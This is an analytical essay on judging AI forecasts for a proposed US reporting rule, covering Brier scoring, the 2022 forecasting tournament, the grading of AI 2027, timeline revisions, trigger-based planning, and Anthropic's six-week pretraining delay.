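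Language models helped present and summarise the experts' comments in the same study. If they helped with the summaries that experts read between rounds, leaving out an unusual objection could have influenced the next ratings. Saeri and colleagues checked the output, but a stronger test would be to have a person summarise some of the comments independently and compare the two versions.

The MATS connection could have affected who took part in the interviews, since researchers whom its members know are probably more worried than average. Of the 25 participants, 20 considered automated AI research one of the gravest AI risks, and ten were recruited through networks and referrals. Even if all ten of those recruits held that view, so did ten of the other 15 (67%). The view would therefore still have majority support without them, although the other 15 were not a random sample either.

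RAND publishes a full list of donors to the centre that produced its review, and Sarma and colleagues started the project themselves. But even if a centre promises that donors don't influence its findings, they may still influence which subjects it can afford to study. The review also recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, yet it was drafted with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This dependence is weak, because people checked the draft. If a person drafted the section on company incentives from the same notes, comparing the two versions would show whether the models had softened it.

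### Five questions for a commissioned study

Suppose a foundation, an AI company or a government department pays for a study of the reporting rule. A reader can put these questions to the people who wrote it:

1. **Who paid for the study, who chose the question, and what did they decide not to ask?** "How can companies report at the lowest cost?" assumes that they should report. "Would reporting harm innovation?" leaves out the possible benefits. The original proposal and the final brief will show whether the question changed.
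2. **Would the advice change if the study covered a shorter or longer period?** A two-year study will include most of the cost of setting up a reporting system, but could miss the year in which the reports matter most.
3. **Who suggested the experts, and who refused to take part?** Besides response rates for each recruitment route, the study should state whether participants needed their employer's permission.
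4. **Who controls the data, and could a critic get the same access?** If only one company can produce the figures, an independent person should at least check how it calculated them and what it left out.
5. **Who could delay, change or stop publication?** The contract should give the researchers the right to publish an unwelcome result by a fixed date. If the funder may remove confidential details, the published version should mark each cut, and someone independent should confirm that none of the cuts hides a conclusion.

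## Checking an analysis against events and using it in decisions

A study of the reporting rule that reaches Congress in December 2026 forecasts that AI will do more than half of Anthropic's research by March 2027, which will prove true or false within months. It also claims that officials would notice an intelligence explosion too late without the rule. That claim may stay unresolved for decades, and if Congress passes the rule, nobody will ever find out whether it was true. Usually, only the near-term forecasts in an analysis can be checked against events. Their accuracy is evidence about the other claims only if skill at near-term forecasting carries over to them.

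### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.01 and 0.36. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

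The score rewards people for stating what they believe. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecast of *p* will on average score

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The second comes from the unpredictability of the event, and no forecaster can reduce it. This unpredictability is also why one event is weak evidence of who forecasts better. If the true chance is 10%, then 10% is the best possible forecast, but one time in ten the event happens and a person who said 60% gets a much better score. Over ten independent events of this kind, the worse forecaster would have the better total score only about 1% of the time.

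The Brier score is nearly useless for rare catastrophes. Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if humanity survives. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. If humanity survives to 2100, these forecasts will score 0.00001 and 0.0009, a difference of less than a thousandth, even though one is about eight times the other.

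### The record so far

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that experts' predictions were no better than other people's. A popular prediction was 15 to 25 years away, whatever year it was made. Many of the dates had not yet passed, so rather than score them all, Armstrong and Sotala compared the experts' predictions with those of amateurs and with ones that had already failed, and could hardly tell them apart. This is good evidence that a confident date from an expert deserved little trust at the time, but weaker evidence about forecasts of a particular test score three years ahead.

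The 2022 tournament provides evidence on those. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on tests: competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), questions about long texts (QuALITY) and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

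| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no event gives average Brier scores of about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Both groups would have scored much better by forecasting 50% every time. But the four events are closer to one surprise than to four, because they all resulted from language models improving faster than people expected. Anyone who had foreseen that would probably have done well on every row.

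The experts' greater accuracy on AI may not reflect knowledge of AI. In the same tournament, forecasters expected green technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts overestimated it more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Specialists in both fields expected more progress than the generalists did, which makes their forecasts more accurate only when a technology advances quickly.

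The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. An analyst who forecasts a company's automation figures should therefore also publish the simple extrapolation and explain any departure from it.

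The most important result for strategy is that the institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. Congress therefore can't settle the argument between sceptics and worried experts by listening to whichever side forecast the last three years better. With 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, the institute could have missed a modest relationship. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

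### *AI 2027* after 20 months

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, makes enough numerical predictions to be checked against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% after more data arrived in July.

The average covers large differences between predictions. The story predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best real score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the story's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. The overall figure also depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combine the predictions.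 Averaging by category gives between 58% and 66%, while counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They publish the spreadsheet and, to their credit, prefer the less flattering method of averaging by category.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but the fact that they were grading their own predictions matters more here. The scenario predicted that coding agents would take instructions through Slack or Teams. They found no especially large use of either, but counted the prediction as right in spirit because people were giving agents more autonomy. An outsider could reasonably mark it half right. Anyone publishing a scenario can avoid this problem by naming an independent grader in advance.

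The timelines model behind the story drew heavier criticism. It extrapolated the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes 4.5, and infinitely many doublings take 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months. On that curve, AI can complete tasks of any length within about four years, whether it starts from 15-minute or 15-second tasks. A detailed outside critique in 2025 objected that there was little evidence for such a curve and that the choice of curve largely determined the model's forecast.

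Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to change the write-up, but defended the acceleration. He argued that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, so the doublings should speed up eventually, though perhaps not at once. The group had also shared a graph with an erroneous curve. Real progress in task length was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph, so a reader's judgement of the forecast depends on which of the two they used.

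By August 2026 the group had accepted much of the objection. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they called it a huge weakness that nobody knows what task length corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite length does. They added a method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the method extrapolates the growth of uplift minus 1.

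Meanwhile the forecast dates had moved away and come back:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 as the most likely year, medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | A company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | A company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
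| November 2026 | The same | All the forecasters: probably during 2027 |

The milestones differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because it predicted a smaller AI speedup to research before that point. Forecasts began to move earlier again in April. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cites faster growth in task length, but Kokotajlo also lowered, from three years to one, the task length he thought full automation of coding required, because a new model had impressed him. If task length doubles every four months, as he estimates, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months (log₂ 3 × 4).

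In November the group changed its forecast much more, mainly because of one estimate. METR had judged that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2^0.8), which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

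So by December 2026 the original story looks too fast on many of the quantities it named, and possibly too slow on the one that matters most for takeoff. The December 2025 revision had lowered expectations for that quantity. But METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, which the same calculation converts to a speed-up from AI of between 1.2 and 2.4. The group also couldn't say with confidence why its model had been wrong. One of its new forecasts keeps only the simulated futures that match the 1.7 and gives a median of February 2027. That is a weak basis for a precise date, because whatever made the model wrong about November may also make it wrong about February. Several simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

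The swings in the group's forecasts matter less to someone advising Congress than to someone betting on a year. The group's central dates for these milestones ranged from 2027 to the early 2030s. A legislature that needs two years to set up a reporting system would have had no time to spare under the earliest date and only a few years to spare under the latest.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

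People act on forecasts, so a forecast can change what it describes. This is called reflexivity. A prediction that a rival will soon have superintelligence may lead investors and governments to fund a race, which makes superintelligence arrive sooner, while a warning may lead them to slow down.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, hopes its forecasts will prompt action that keeps them from coming true. *First look* (Axios, 2026) reports that the group now proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040. It also published its November forecast with a plea for an industry-wide pause.

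When a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, which is called reflexivity, a useful warning can score worse than a complacent forecast. For example, an analyst tells Congress that there is a 60% chance of a serious accident by 2030. Congress passes a law that cuts the chance to 20%, and no accident happens. The analyst's Brier score is 0.36, while a colleague who said 10% and advised doing nothing gets a better score of 0.01. The analyst could have protected their record by giving two forecasts, 60% without the law and 20% with it. Because the law passed, only the 20% forecast could be scored, and it would get 0.04. The 60% forecast, which justified the law, could not be scored.

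Forecasters can use the same reasoning as an excuse, because anyone can claim that their warning prevented the disaster. To limit this, a forecaster can state in advance which actions would void a forecast and how much each would move it. The AI Futures Project has done part of this. Its 2027 forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which leaves room to argue about what counts as substantial. But it has modelled the voluntary steps that Anthropic took in November, and found that they shifted the arrival of automated researchers by about two weeks at most. If automated researchers have not arrived by the end of 2028, the group will not be able to blame those steps.

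### From forecasts to triggers

In RAND's review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues respond to this poor record by advising planners to treat forecasts as scenarios, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. Planners include a scenario if it is plausible, would matter a great deal and needs preparation that nobody has done. They then decide which observations would call for a reassessment.

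They would also time each action according to the relevant evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do and whether this changes the balance between attackers and defenders. Help for workers can wait for signs of displacement in the labour market. Research investment should continue regardless of beliefs about timelines. They suggest triggers such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own, or automating more than half of AI research.

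The second trigger may be very close. Anthropic's two figures for the share of its research done by AI are 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line through them reaches 50% in January 2027. An S-shaped curve, which is more usual for a share that starts near zero, reaches 50% around the beginning of October 2026. Two points aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and Anthropic's measure may not match what RAND means by automation. But an official who set this trigger in the spring and checked it once a year would probably miss it.

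A trigger also has to allow for the time the response takes. If officials need six months to set up an office, and AI's share grows by five percentage points a month, they have to start when the share is 20% for the office to be working when it reaches 50%. It is easy to overlook this and set the trigger at 50%, because that sounds like a natural point at which to become alarmed.

Companies are now discussing triggers for themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One limit would use perplexity, a concrete number that falls as models improve. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A perplexity of eight means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if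 it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

It also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan (2026) noted this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own curve in reply. A company could stop at the limit and keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that companies could game the limit. For example, a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z", and it would predict ordinary text badly. Larsen and colleagues would still include such a limit alongside other measures. A sensible version of the reporting rule would require an early report if a company crosses either a perplexity limit or a set level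 of automation, so that a company couldn't avoid reporting by gaming one measure.

A decision that Anthropic made in late 2026 is a good case for the conditional forecasts that Sarma and colleagues also recommend.

### Six weeks or three days

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called it very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

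A day later, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project's model gave a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days. He thought this estimate was slightly too low.

The assumption that shrinks six weeks to a few days is that research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff and its existing AI systems can go on testing ideas, and the next model will benefit from them when training starts. What the company loses is the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those weeks. A much simpler calculation than the group's own shows how this works. If research runs at pace *v*₀ with the old model and *v*₁ with the new one, a delay of *D* days costs *D*(*v*₁ − *v*₀) in progress, and making that up at the faster pace takes

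*D* × (*v*₁ − *v*₀)/*v*₁ days.

With *D* at 42 days and *v*₀ at 1.7 times the historical rate, the result depends heavily on how much the new model would help:

| Pace with the new model | Delay in dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2.3 days |
| 2.0 | 6.3 days |
| 2.5 | 13.4 days |

If all research stopped as well, the delay would be the full 42 days. The length of the delay therefore depends mainly on how much better the next model would be at AI research than the current one, and Anthropic is in the best position to estimate that. The group had just underestimated how much AI speeds up research, and if it is still doing so, the true delay is longer than three days.

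Restrictions that apply repeatedly have larger effects. Amodei also committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. Lifland estimates that repeating this wait throughout takeoff would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their results are consistent with Lifland's but do not independently confirm them, because they used the same group's model. Limiting the research itself has a still larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping research on capabilities at 15% of companies' computing power from January 2027 would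 delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

A median delay in capabilities leaves out the purpose Amodei gave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that six weeks of security work cut the chance of a rival stealing the next model from 20% to 10%, and that a theft would shorten Anthropic's lead by six months. The work would then save 18 days of lead on average, so the security benefit could easily exceed two or three days. Better alignment would not show up as a delay at all. Other companies' reactions could matter more than the security or alignment benefits. If they copy the delay, its effect spreads across the industry, but if they use it to overtake Anthropic, dangerous capabilities may arrive just as soon from a less careful developer.

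Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they compare the six weeks with different things. The delay is a real sacrifice compared with the few months that separate the leading companies, but almost nothing compared with the many years Lifland expects it will take to make superintelligence safe. A legislator should use the first comparison to judge whether a company will make sacrifices for safety, and the second to decide whether voluntary delays make a law unnecessary. On the second comparison, the case for leaving matters to the companies looks weak even if the true figure is five times Lifland's.

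Parts of this analysis can be checked within weeks. Anthropic can say when pretraining begins and which security and alignment work it finished in the meantime. If it finished none, the whole benefit may be little more than two or three days.
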